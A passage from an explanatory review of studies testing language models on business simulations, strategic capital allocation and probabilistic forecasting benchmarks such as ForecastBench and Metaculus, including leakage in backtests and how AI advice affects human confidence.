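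As a remedy, Romasanta and colleagues emphasise asking the model for the strongest case for the unfashionable option. This should bring out arguments that a popular recommendation leaves out. It is best to ask without revealing a preference, since models also tend to agree with the user's view. But a model can write a persuasive case for almost anything. The agents with opposing beliefs about immigration produced reports that passed review at about the same rate, so a good argument for cheap bags is weak evidence that the owner should sell them. None of these studies tested whether managers who ask for the opposite case make better decisions.

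The opposite case is more useful if it includes what would have to be true for the other option to be better. Suppose the owner makes $20 on each bag and sells 50 a week, for a weekly profit of $1,000. At a lower price the profit would be $12 a bag, and the owner would need to sell 84 a week to do better. The choice depends on whether a price cut would raise sales by about two thirds. The owner can't get that answer from the chatbot, but could test it by cutting the price for a few weeks and counting the bags sold.

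## Running a simulated company: decisions with measured results

The bag seller can test a price cut in a few weeks. A bigger decision may take years to show results, and nobody can replay those years with a different choice. In a business simulation, a program calculates how each decision affects sales and cash, and researchers can rerun the same years with another model in charge.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation.

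### A battery maker with two products

The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery. The rest comes from supercapacitors, a newer technology that few customers want yet. Each year the models received the company's results, customers' preferences and market news, and replied with 14 numbers and an explanation. For each product, the numbers were a price, a sales forecast and spending on five kinds of research.

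The research budget is at most 3% of forecast revenue, so it can't cover everything. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery, and good management can only soften this. Supercapacitors need several years of steady research before they meet customers' needs, but their sales can then grow very fast. A player who ignores them can still earn a good profit by cutting costs in the battery business, while one who spends too much on them too early runs out of the profits that pay for the research. The player can also be fired, for example if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in one year or the company loses money three years in a row.

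Some models had evidently learned from teaching materials that explain how to win. When asked about Back Bay Battery by name, four of six models gave detailed descriptions that matched those materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company "EnergyCo" and supercapacitors "Quantum Storage Cells". When asked about EnergyCo, none of the six models gave useful advice, and four invented a simulation. That check used only the new name, so a model given the whole case might still recognise it. But recognising the case should have raised scores, so it can't easily explain the newest models' poor results.

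The score combines total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year (which the researchers leave out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice). They put each result on a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled result = (result − worst run) ÷ (best run − worst run)

The score is the average of the three scaled results. Suppose company A has 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.05 for supercapacitors, while company B has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.57, although A made more profit.

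For comparison, Allen and McDonald used the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading US university, from courses taught between 2018 and 2025.

### Why scores rose and then fell

Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the average student. Scores then rose until early 2025. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the student average. GPT-5 made a fairly high profit but had very little revenue from supercapacitors.

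GPT-5's explanations suggest how this happened. It once paused all supercapacitor research, citing "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Both points are true at the start of the simulation. But a long lead time is a reason to start early, and the product will keep fitting the market poorly until somebody funds the work to improve it, so a model that skips the research this year can give the same reasons next year.

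Suppose the research takes four years. A player who starts in year 1 has a better product by year 5, soon after the old market declines. A more cautious player, who waits for the decline and starts in year 5, finishes just as the simulation ends. There is little warning in the cautious player's accounts, because profits look healthy until the market declines.

Being fired early also lowered the newest models' revenue, so the researchers repeated the test in a basic version without firing. GPT-5 and o3 again earned high profits and little from supercapacitors. But GPT-5.2, one of the newest models tested, rose sharply to first place, and o3-mini fell sharply. o3-mini's earlier lead had often come more from cautious pricing, which reduced its risk of being fired, than from heavy investment in supercapacitors. The bias towards the existing business appears in both versions, but the claim that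 newer models are worse at strategy depends partly on the firing rule.

An unclear goal also explains some of the bias. In the standard prompt, the researchers asked for strategic decisions without saying whether profit or growth mattered more. When they told the models to maximise supercapacitor revenue while keeping the existing business profitable, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better. Models like o3-mini did much worse, because they overspent on supercapacitors and were fired in the simulation for their losses.

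### Whether training made the models cautious

Allen and McDonald suggest that training models to excel at coding, chat and science may have left them less able to handle uncertainty. They base this on comparing models' results in the simulation with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Up to early 2025, models with higher GPQA scores also tended to do better in the simulation, but among the latest models, those with higher scores tended to do worse.

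This shows that a model can be strong in one ability and weak in the other, but not that training on checkable answers caused the decline. The models differ in many other ways, and nobody varied the training while keeping the rest the same. The explanation also doesn't fit o3-mini and o4-mini well, since both are reasoning models and they had the two highest scores. And if the training rewards right answers but doesn't penalize wrong guesses, it isn't obvious why it would discourage a risky investment. A better test would train copies of one base model on different amounts of checkable problems and have each copy run the battery maker.

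### How much one simulation can show

A model can do well in one simulation and badly in another. GPT-4o beat the student average when running the simulated battery maker. In an earlier company simulation, described in heise online's *AI as boss*, it beat students on almost every measure, but the virtual board fired it sooner than any of them. It had adapted poorly to shocks such as a slump during the coronavirus pandemic.

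A more basic objection is that Back Bay Battery rewards investing by design. The right research always works, so refusing to invest looks like a mistake. But if the research costs 20 and a successful product earns 100, investing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 20%. If only one in ten such technologies succeeded, refusing would be the better choice. To separate good judgement from a general tendency to invest, researchers would need versions in which supercapacitors fail and the market reports contain some evidence that they will.

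*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) similarly objects that simulations test decisions against known payoffs rather than testing foresight about real uncertainty. Predicting live events avoids this problem. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes one such test, which used crowdfunding projects.

Weighting the three results equally is also debatable. In the example above, company A would score higher than B if profit counted for more than 56% of the score and the other two results split the rest equally. An owner who lives off the profits might reasonably prefer A. The models weren't told the weights, so a low score may reflect a different goal as well as poor judgement.

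The students are an imperfect benchmark too, so falling below their average doesn't show that a model is worse than an experienced manager. Their course covered the choice between existing and new businesses, so they probably expected the simulation to reward investment. Their profits also varied widely. The average was $62.1 million, and the published standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million.

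*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the study's journal issue, argues that companies will hand decisions to AI first where they can measure its performance. A company that chose a model by its battery score would partly be selecting for willingness to invest, whether or not investing was profitable in its own market.

### Results from 2026 models

The published battery tests end with models from December 2025, but other simulations have tested newer ones. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran a software start-up for 500 simulated days, beginning with $1 million and no customers. The score was the cash left at the end, so it didn't depend on how different measures were weighted. The models had to infer what customers wanted from sales records, cancellations and social media posts.

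Each model had three attempts, and only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any of them with more than $1 million. A simple rule-based program beat every model. The older Claude Opus 4.7 started cutting spending and saving cash early, much like the cautious models in the battery simulation. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became passive once it had built up some cash, and its customer numbers later fell to zero. The score is the final cash balance, which reflects little of that loss because it gives no credit for the company's future. This is the opposite of the battery score's weakness.

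Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, put eight companies in one market for 500 days, each starting with $500,000 and run by a different model. In some runs, a fixed rule replaced one of the models. The score was final cash plus the resale value of stock, minus the company's starting value:

| Who ran the company | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,940 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,440 |
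| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,040 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,300 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 |

The researchers had picked the rule after a search through 75 simulated markets, an advantage over the models, which had no such practice. The two leading models still beat it comfortably. Astra kept trimming stock and unused capacity, while Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and cut back when demand weakened. Claude Sonnet 5, near the bottom, spent more on development and innovation when it had Sol as a rival. Matching spending to demand seems to have mattered more here than being bold, although the researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

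The result also depended on the competition. Replacing the rule with Sol raised the company's score by about $132,000 on average but lowered its rivals' combined score by $221,000. Replacing the rule with Astra raised both scores.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller simulation of a coffee supply chain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most over 90 days, closely followed by Astra. So the best current models can run some simulated businesses at a profit, and the 2025 battery scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

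### Plans that obey the rules but move too little money

The battery results raise the question of whether models are generally too cautious. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with decisions about moving capital between a company's divisions. Its test is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to the start-up simulation. In each of 13 scenarios, the model saw the company's finances, its earlier decisions and conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. It then proposed how much capital to move and where.

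The five models, all small or fairly old, produced valid plans in 60 of 65 cases. They scored between 79 and 93 out of 100 for following the constraints, but only 58 to 70 for moving an appropriate amount of money. The most common fault, in 21 cases, was a plan that was too cautious for the company's situation.

In one scenario, a division had a fast-growing market, but the company had a lot of debt and only 8.2 months of cash left. The marketing chief wanted to move 20% to 25% of the capital. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief, moving 21%, and scored 54. Nemotron moved 6% and scored 61, while Qwen-Plus moved 7% and scored 68. The highest scores went to GPT-OSS-20B, which moved 12% and scored 85, and Gemma, which moved 14% and scored 82.

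It is debatable whether the two smallest plans were too timid. The technology chief had warned that the growing division could absorb only six percentage points until it had better infrastructure. Dai and colleagues criticise Claude for exceeding that limit, but Gemma's plan apparently exceeded it too and still scored 82. The scoring rules reflect the researchers' view of how to balance the advice, and another expert might have ranked the 6% plan first.

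The same mistake can also favour a newer business. In another scenario, a growing division had received several rounds of investment before a shock wiped out 35% of its market. Claude scored 35 because it stuck to the earlier plan of backing the division and moved only 3% of the capital. Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88.

Each model attempted each scenario only once, and no human managers took the test. The results are reasonable evidence that a plan can satisfy every constraint and still be poor, but weak evidence about how cautious today's leading models are.

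### Estimates that don't reach the decision

A model can also make a poor decision when it has the information to make a better one. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this with three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b) in games with a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card or strategy. For each game, they trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate the hidden fact from the model's internal activity just before it chose a move. They also asked the model about the hidden fact directly.

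The probe was more accurate than the model's stated answer in four of five comparisons. The exception was a word-guessing game, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe. This resembles the earlier finding that models' internal signals of accuracy can differ from their stated confidence.

The moves were often worse than either estimate would justify. In the simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and the opponent picks A with a fixed but hidden probability. Suppose that when the model plays A, it scores 6 points if the opponent also plays A and 2 otherwise. When it plays B, it scores 3 if the opponent plays A and 5 otherwise. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points and B averages 3.6. A model that plays each half the time averages only 4.2.

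Choosing the best move given the probe's estimate would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of these games. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random moves. Part of the problem was that the models favoured whichever move was labelled A. They often gave the better move a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but were much less likely to pick it when it was labelled B. They still favoured A after the researchers swapped the labels.

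In this game, the best estimate is close to a count of the opponent's past moves, so the 95% figure isn't strong evidence of hidden insight. A probe that used only the moves listed in the prompt did nearly as well as the one that used the model's internal activity. The models failed to use a simple count to compare two payoffs. The prompt also required them to reply with just a letter, which left them little room to work through the comparison in writing.

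Giving the models the probe's estimate in the prompt changed their moves but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The gap between stated estimates and moves may be smaller in newer models. In GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared when there were two possible moves but returned when there were three.

Nobody has run the same test on the battery maker, so we don't know whether GPT-5 estimated the supercapacitor market better than its decisions suggest. The owner of the second shop can separate estimating from deciding by asking the model for the chance of success and the likely gain and loss, then comparing the options in a spreadsheet. This keeps the model's bias toward the option labeled A out of the comparison, but it can't correct a bad estimate.

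## Forecasts: probabilities checked against what happened

A simulated company gives clear results, but only under rules its designers chose. A forecast about a real event can also be checked clearly, once the outcome is known. Suppose the owner of the bag shop would need a loan to open a second shop, and asks a chatbot how likely the central bank is to cut interest rates by June. By July, anybody can check whether the bank cut them. One forecast proves little, but researchers can collect hundreds and calculate a Brier score.

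Forecasting is also where models have come closest to matching the best people, called superforecasters for their record of unusual accuracy over many questions. The main comparison between the two is an ongoing test called ForecastBench.

### How ForecastBench works

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, the institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Software writes half of the questions from databases, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain 30-day period than it averaged over the past year. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1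 sells for 36 cents, the traders as a group are treating the event as about 36% likely.

Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, and some questions are much harder than others. The institute therefore subtracts a measure of difficulty from each Brier score. For a market question, that measure is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the price's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% gets 0.01, for an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. Database questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well many forecasters did.

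The institute then adds the average difficulty back and converts the result into a Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √score)

Perfect foresight gives 100, and a raw Brier score of 0.25, which is what always answering 50% earns, gives 50.

### Likely parity with superforecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

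Parity seems to have come a little earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models forecast, and has another model review their reasoning before it settles on a probability. The p-value for the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters was 0.41, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

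A large p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, because a small sample can fail to show a real difference. By August, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters had answered were settled. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with models being ahead.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the models keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better than individuals. Many questions also suit software. For example, "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a market question, but climate records provide much of the answer. Good Judgment's earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*,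 relayed a concern that with so many systems entering, one will eventually pass by luck.

How much the old baseline matters depends on whether superforecasters have improved since 2024 and on how well the difficulty adjustment works. In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. The baseline also favours the human forecasters because, as a reader of the institute's earlier article pointed out, it is the median of a whole crowd's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment replies that a round in the same format would only produce another baseline that goes out of date.

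A better answer to most of these objections comes from a different contest. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same new questions as the bots, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It then compares the Pros with a team of the ten best bots. Below zero, the Pros are ahead:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
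| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring result has a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap for the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. These results don't fit Good Judgment's statement in July, which cited Metaculus as evidence that people were still winning "by a large margin" and described 2025 better than 2026. The best individuals still have an edge, as four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer.

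So two tests with different weaknesses support the same conclusion. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he writes that he now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

### Who beats the market price

ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for each market question, so a system could do well by repeating it. GPT-4.5 roughly did this, as its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and 26 of 122 were identical to them. Dominus (2026) therefore asked in *The Copier Line* which entrants had added anything to the price.

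With 527 entrants, some will look good by luck, as with the many tests of the voucher data, so Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. After the correction, 442 entrants were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without it, only two clearly beat the market:

| Forecaster | Adjusted score on market questions | 95% interval | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
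| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | +0.0076 | | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, shown the price | | | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | | | 51.5 |

Dominus argues that it is fair to leave these two uncorrected because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters but is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had scored so well, presumably on many of the same questions.

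The figure of 442 also makes the results look slightly worse than they are, because the adjusted score uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw one that was ten days older and slightly less accurate. Some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw. But on the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries score no better than copying that older price would, and the institute's own models did worse than copying even when given the price.

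The index is also a poor guide to progress over time because its formula includes the average difficulty of the questions. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the average difficulty had risen, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed.

Football gave a similar result. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four chatbots with web search forecast all 104 matches about a day before each one, and place virtual bets of up to $100. They added up the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so giving each outcome a third would score 0.667:

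| Forecaster | Brier score | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.469 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | −18% |
| Grok | 0.471 | +10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | +4% |

All four chatbots picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities were close to the market's. Their returns differed mostly because of how they bet. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast and then bet against the favourite 58% of the time. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made about 10%, as much as the best chatbot. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament, so the returns partly reflect luck. The Brier scores give no sign that any chatbot had information the market lacked.

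### Good rankings without good probabilities

Some decisions need only a ranking. An investor who can fund only one project needs to know which is best more than its exact chance of success. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tested how well language models rank projects, using 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The researchers collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone could know the outcomes.

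Each of 19 models read two anonymous project summaries of about 500 words, wrote an analysis and picked the project it expected to raise more money. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons, and projects were ranked by their number of wins. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, a few each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without internet access.

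The measure was the rank correlation between predicted and actual order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank errors) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 means a typical prediction was about six places off. A correlation of 0.45 means it was about nine places off, and a random order would be off by about twelve.

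That is an impressive result for the models, but *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* reports a p-value of 0.063 for the gap between Gemini and the best investor, so chance can't be ruled out. Three investors are also too few to represent the profession. Picking the best of 19 models makes the winner look slightly better than it is, but most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's score wasn't a fluke. The Claude models scored near the bottom of the group.

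Nobody asked the models for probabilities, so the tournament can't show whether they were calibrated. Suppose three projects have a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of reaching their goals, and a model gives them 70%, 80% and 90%. The model ranks them correctly, but an investor who relies on its estimates and needs better than a 40% chance would back all three, even though none meets that threshold.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models how likely each of 675 late-stage cancer trials was to be completed. About three quarters were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a completed trial a higher probability than a stopped one about 77% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. But it answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 it would have scored by giving every trial the average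 completion rate.

### Forecasts that hold back from the evidence

Models can also be too hesitant. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate, as of October, the probability that voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The model found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries, which gives 1.34 million, just above the threshold. It called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%, but turnout was over 2 million.

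The calculation alone didn't justify great confidence. If the estimate could easily be off by 200,000 in either direction, the chance of passing 1.3 million was only about 58%. Doubt about the ratio was a reason to move towards 50%, but the model went well past that, to 25%. Its Brier score on the question was 0.56, compared with the 0.18 it would have received for a forecast of 58%.

FutureSearch, which tests forecasting agents, gives other examples. The model described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution and cited a precedent, but put the probability at 8%. The council adopted one by that route. The model also gave a 10% chance of direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, and Trump phoned Maduro the next month. Its forecast for the Argentine peso was too high. It gave an 85% chance that the peso would lose at least 8% of its value, and the peso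 lost about 5%.

These cases come from a review of 130 of the model's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the problem is. Calling them "underconfident" is slightly odd, since giving the resolution an 8% chance means being 92% confident that it would fail, but the model was underconfident in its own analysis. FutureSearch suggests that training against overconfidence may be responsible, but hasn't tested this. For a user, the reasoning is worth reading even if the final number looks clear.

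In the World Cup forecasts, all four chatbots were underconfident in the usual sense that their top picks won more often than their forecast probabilities implied. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.12. Part of this apparent underconfidence came from favourites winning more often than the odds implied, which would have made any forecaster who followed the odds look too cautious.

### When the answer leaks into the test

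Forecasts in ForecastBench, Metaculus, the World Cup test and the Kickstarter tournament could be scored only after the events happened. It is much faster to backtest a model, as with the trading strategies, by asking it about past events and hiding everything published after a certain date, but information about the outcome can still reach the model.

Web search can leak later information into a forecasting test, even when results are filtered by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for information on 393 settled questions, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81% and 55%.

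The leaks have ordinary causes. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another long-range missile before 2024, Google returned a 2017 tracking page that its owners had kept updating. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023. Some pages carry the wrong date. Omissions can also reveal an outcome. For example, a timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war implies that there wasn't one.

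El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving the open model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. An impressive backtest result could therefore come entirely from leaked answers.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists stop writing about it, so someone who later writes test questions from news articles will rarely include it. A model could then guess that any company in the test survived.

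The third source is the model's own memory of events before its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Even a faint memory helps a lot. Say an honest forecast for an event that happened would have been 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score is 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, express this as

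score with leak = (1 − w)² × honest score

where w is how far the memory moves the forecast towards the outcome. Half the movement removes 75% of the error.

The standard check for memorisation is whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than after it. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which the models couldn't have memorised, and four of the five still did better on the earlier ones. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their training ends, and nobody can distinguish that from memorisation using the scores alone. It does help to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes, or to look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff.

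Fezzi's cancer trials had leaks of both kinds. The registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, which is low when a trial stops early, so the input revealed part of the outcome. The models could also name the exact registry number of 43% to 69% of the trials from the design alone. Without patient numbers, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 90% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 84% of the time. On trials that ended after GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, these rates fell to 72% and 65%, so the models had some real skill, but much less than the first test suggested.

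FutureSearch's test saves web pages while a question is still open, which keeps out later edits. This requires planning, though, and later models need a new set. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) instead builds questions from a news archive for any past date and screens the web pages. It warns against filters that use the correct answer to decide what to remove, because the gaps they leave can then depend on the outcome.

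### Search and averaging

Search should help, since a model without it has no news from after its cutoff. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models only the question. On events after their cutoffs, the models scored 0.183 to 0.192, only a little better than the 0.216 from always giving the average rate of "yes". Newer Claude versions weren't significantly better than older ones, which suggests that a stronger model can't make up for missing news.

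The benefit of search is harder to measure. In El Lahib and colleagues' test, clean pages made almost no difference (0.242 with them, 0.244 without), but the test covered only one mid-sized open model, on questions where the search engine had turned up the answer. The leading systems on ForecastBench and Metaculus search extensively, but they also differ from the rest in many other ways, and Metaculus avoids crediting its winning bot's success to the bot's research steps.

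Averaging forecasts helps up to a point. In spring 2026, the best Metaculus bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much bigger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, because most of the extra bots were weaker. Averaging repeated forecasts from one model helps even less. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), averaging three forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.143. As with numerical ranges, averaging can't remove an error that all the attempts share.

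### Recalibrating on past forecasts

If a model's past forecasts were wrong in a regular way, a simple formula can correct new ones. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p):

new odds = c × (old odds)^a

Forecasts move away from 50% when a is above 1 and towards 50% when a is below 1, while c shifts them all towards yes or no. For example, with c = 1 and a = 1.73, a 70% forecast has odds of 2.33, which become about 4.3, or a probability of 81%.

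The formula's parameters have to be fitted to the model's own past forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried this value of a on the theory that models hedge too much, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. When researchers fitted the formula to Claude Sonnet 4's past forecasts, its Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.129, and its calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.034. Recalibration helped far more than averaging did, but it closed only a fifth of the gap to the human Brier score of 0.061 on those questions.

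The formula couldn't have closed the whole gap, because it keeps forecasts in the same order. If a model's forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones, they still won't after the adjustment. The method works best for models that rank events well but give extreme probabilities, as DeepSeek did in the cancer trials, where the method lowered its Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148.

A correction can also work for one subject but not another. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that a model was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from an economic database. It therefore added a separate shift for each source. Like widening ranges, this requires a record of similar questions, which someone with a single question doesn't have.

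### Starting from the market price

A market price, where one exists, is the best readily available forecast. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts. The probabilities from crowds and markets generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some important areas.

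It is less certain whether a model can improve on the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a forecasting company's study, bases that conclusion on 25 ForecastBench rounds. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that adding a language model to a recalibrated outside forecast slightly improved the Brier score on 4,974 questions, from 0.0757 to 0.0732. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining a model with the market beat the market alone, but only for contracts on which words company executives would say in calls with investors. Traders probably follow those contracts less closely than elections, which leaves more room for improvement.

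The shop owner's question about interest rates is closer to the other extreme. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, and the system did as well as the market. Its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better, and Good Judgment says they also beat Polymarket on 16 Senate races in November 2026, by 0.086 to 0.101 with Alaska still undecided. The Senate result is weak evidence because it covers only 16 races on one night and was scored by the company that sells the forecasts, but it fits the ForecastBench result that skilled people can improve on a market price.

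The owner can look up the market's probability of a rate cut in a minute, and would need a good reason to prefer a chatbot's figure. But nobody trades contracts on whether a second bag shop will make a profit, so the owner has no market probability to start from. There is also no record of similar forecasts to use in correcting the model's answer.

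## What happens when people act on the answers

The bag shop owner has no market price or past record to go by when deciding how much to trust the chatbot. That decision can go wrong even when the answer is useful. In one experiment, a model's help raised people's accuracy but also made them much more overconfident. In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, similar advice seems to have helped stronger businesses and harmed weaker ones.

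### More right answers, and even more confidence

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people yes-or-no questions that took some reasoning. On their own, people got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right. Models of similar accuracy were far more overconfident.

In another experiment, people answered each question and stated their confidence, then could revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and others also saw the model's confidence. A control group revised without help.

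| Participants | What they saw | Rise in accuracy (points) | Rise in overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Answer only | 5.6 to 7 | 4.2 |
| Everyone | Answer and confidence | 5.6 to 7 | 7.6 |
| Less confident at first | Answer only | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Less confident at first | Answer and confidence | 11.9 | 14.1 |

People's overconfidence roughly doubled when they saw the model's answer and nearly tripled when they also saw its confidence. Accuracy and confidence hardly changed among people who had been fairly sure of their own answer.

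The value of this help depends on what people do with it. Suppose acting on an answer gains $100 if it is right and loses $300 if it is wrong, so acting pays only when the chance of being right is above 75%. People who are 70% confident would not act. After seeing a model's answer and confidence, they are right about 72% of the time but feel about 84% sure, so they act and lose an average of $12 each time (0.72 × 100 − 0.28 × 300).

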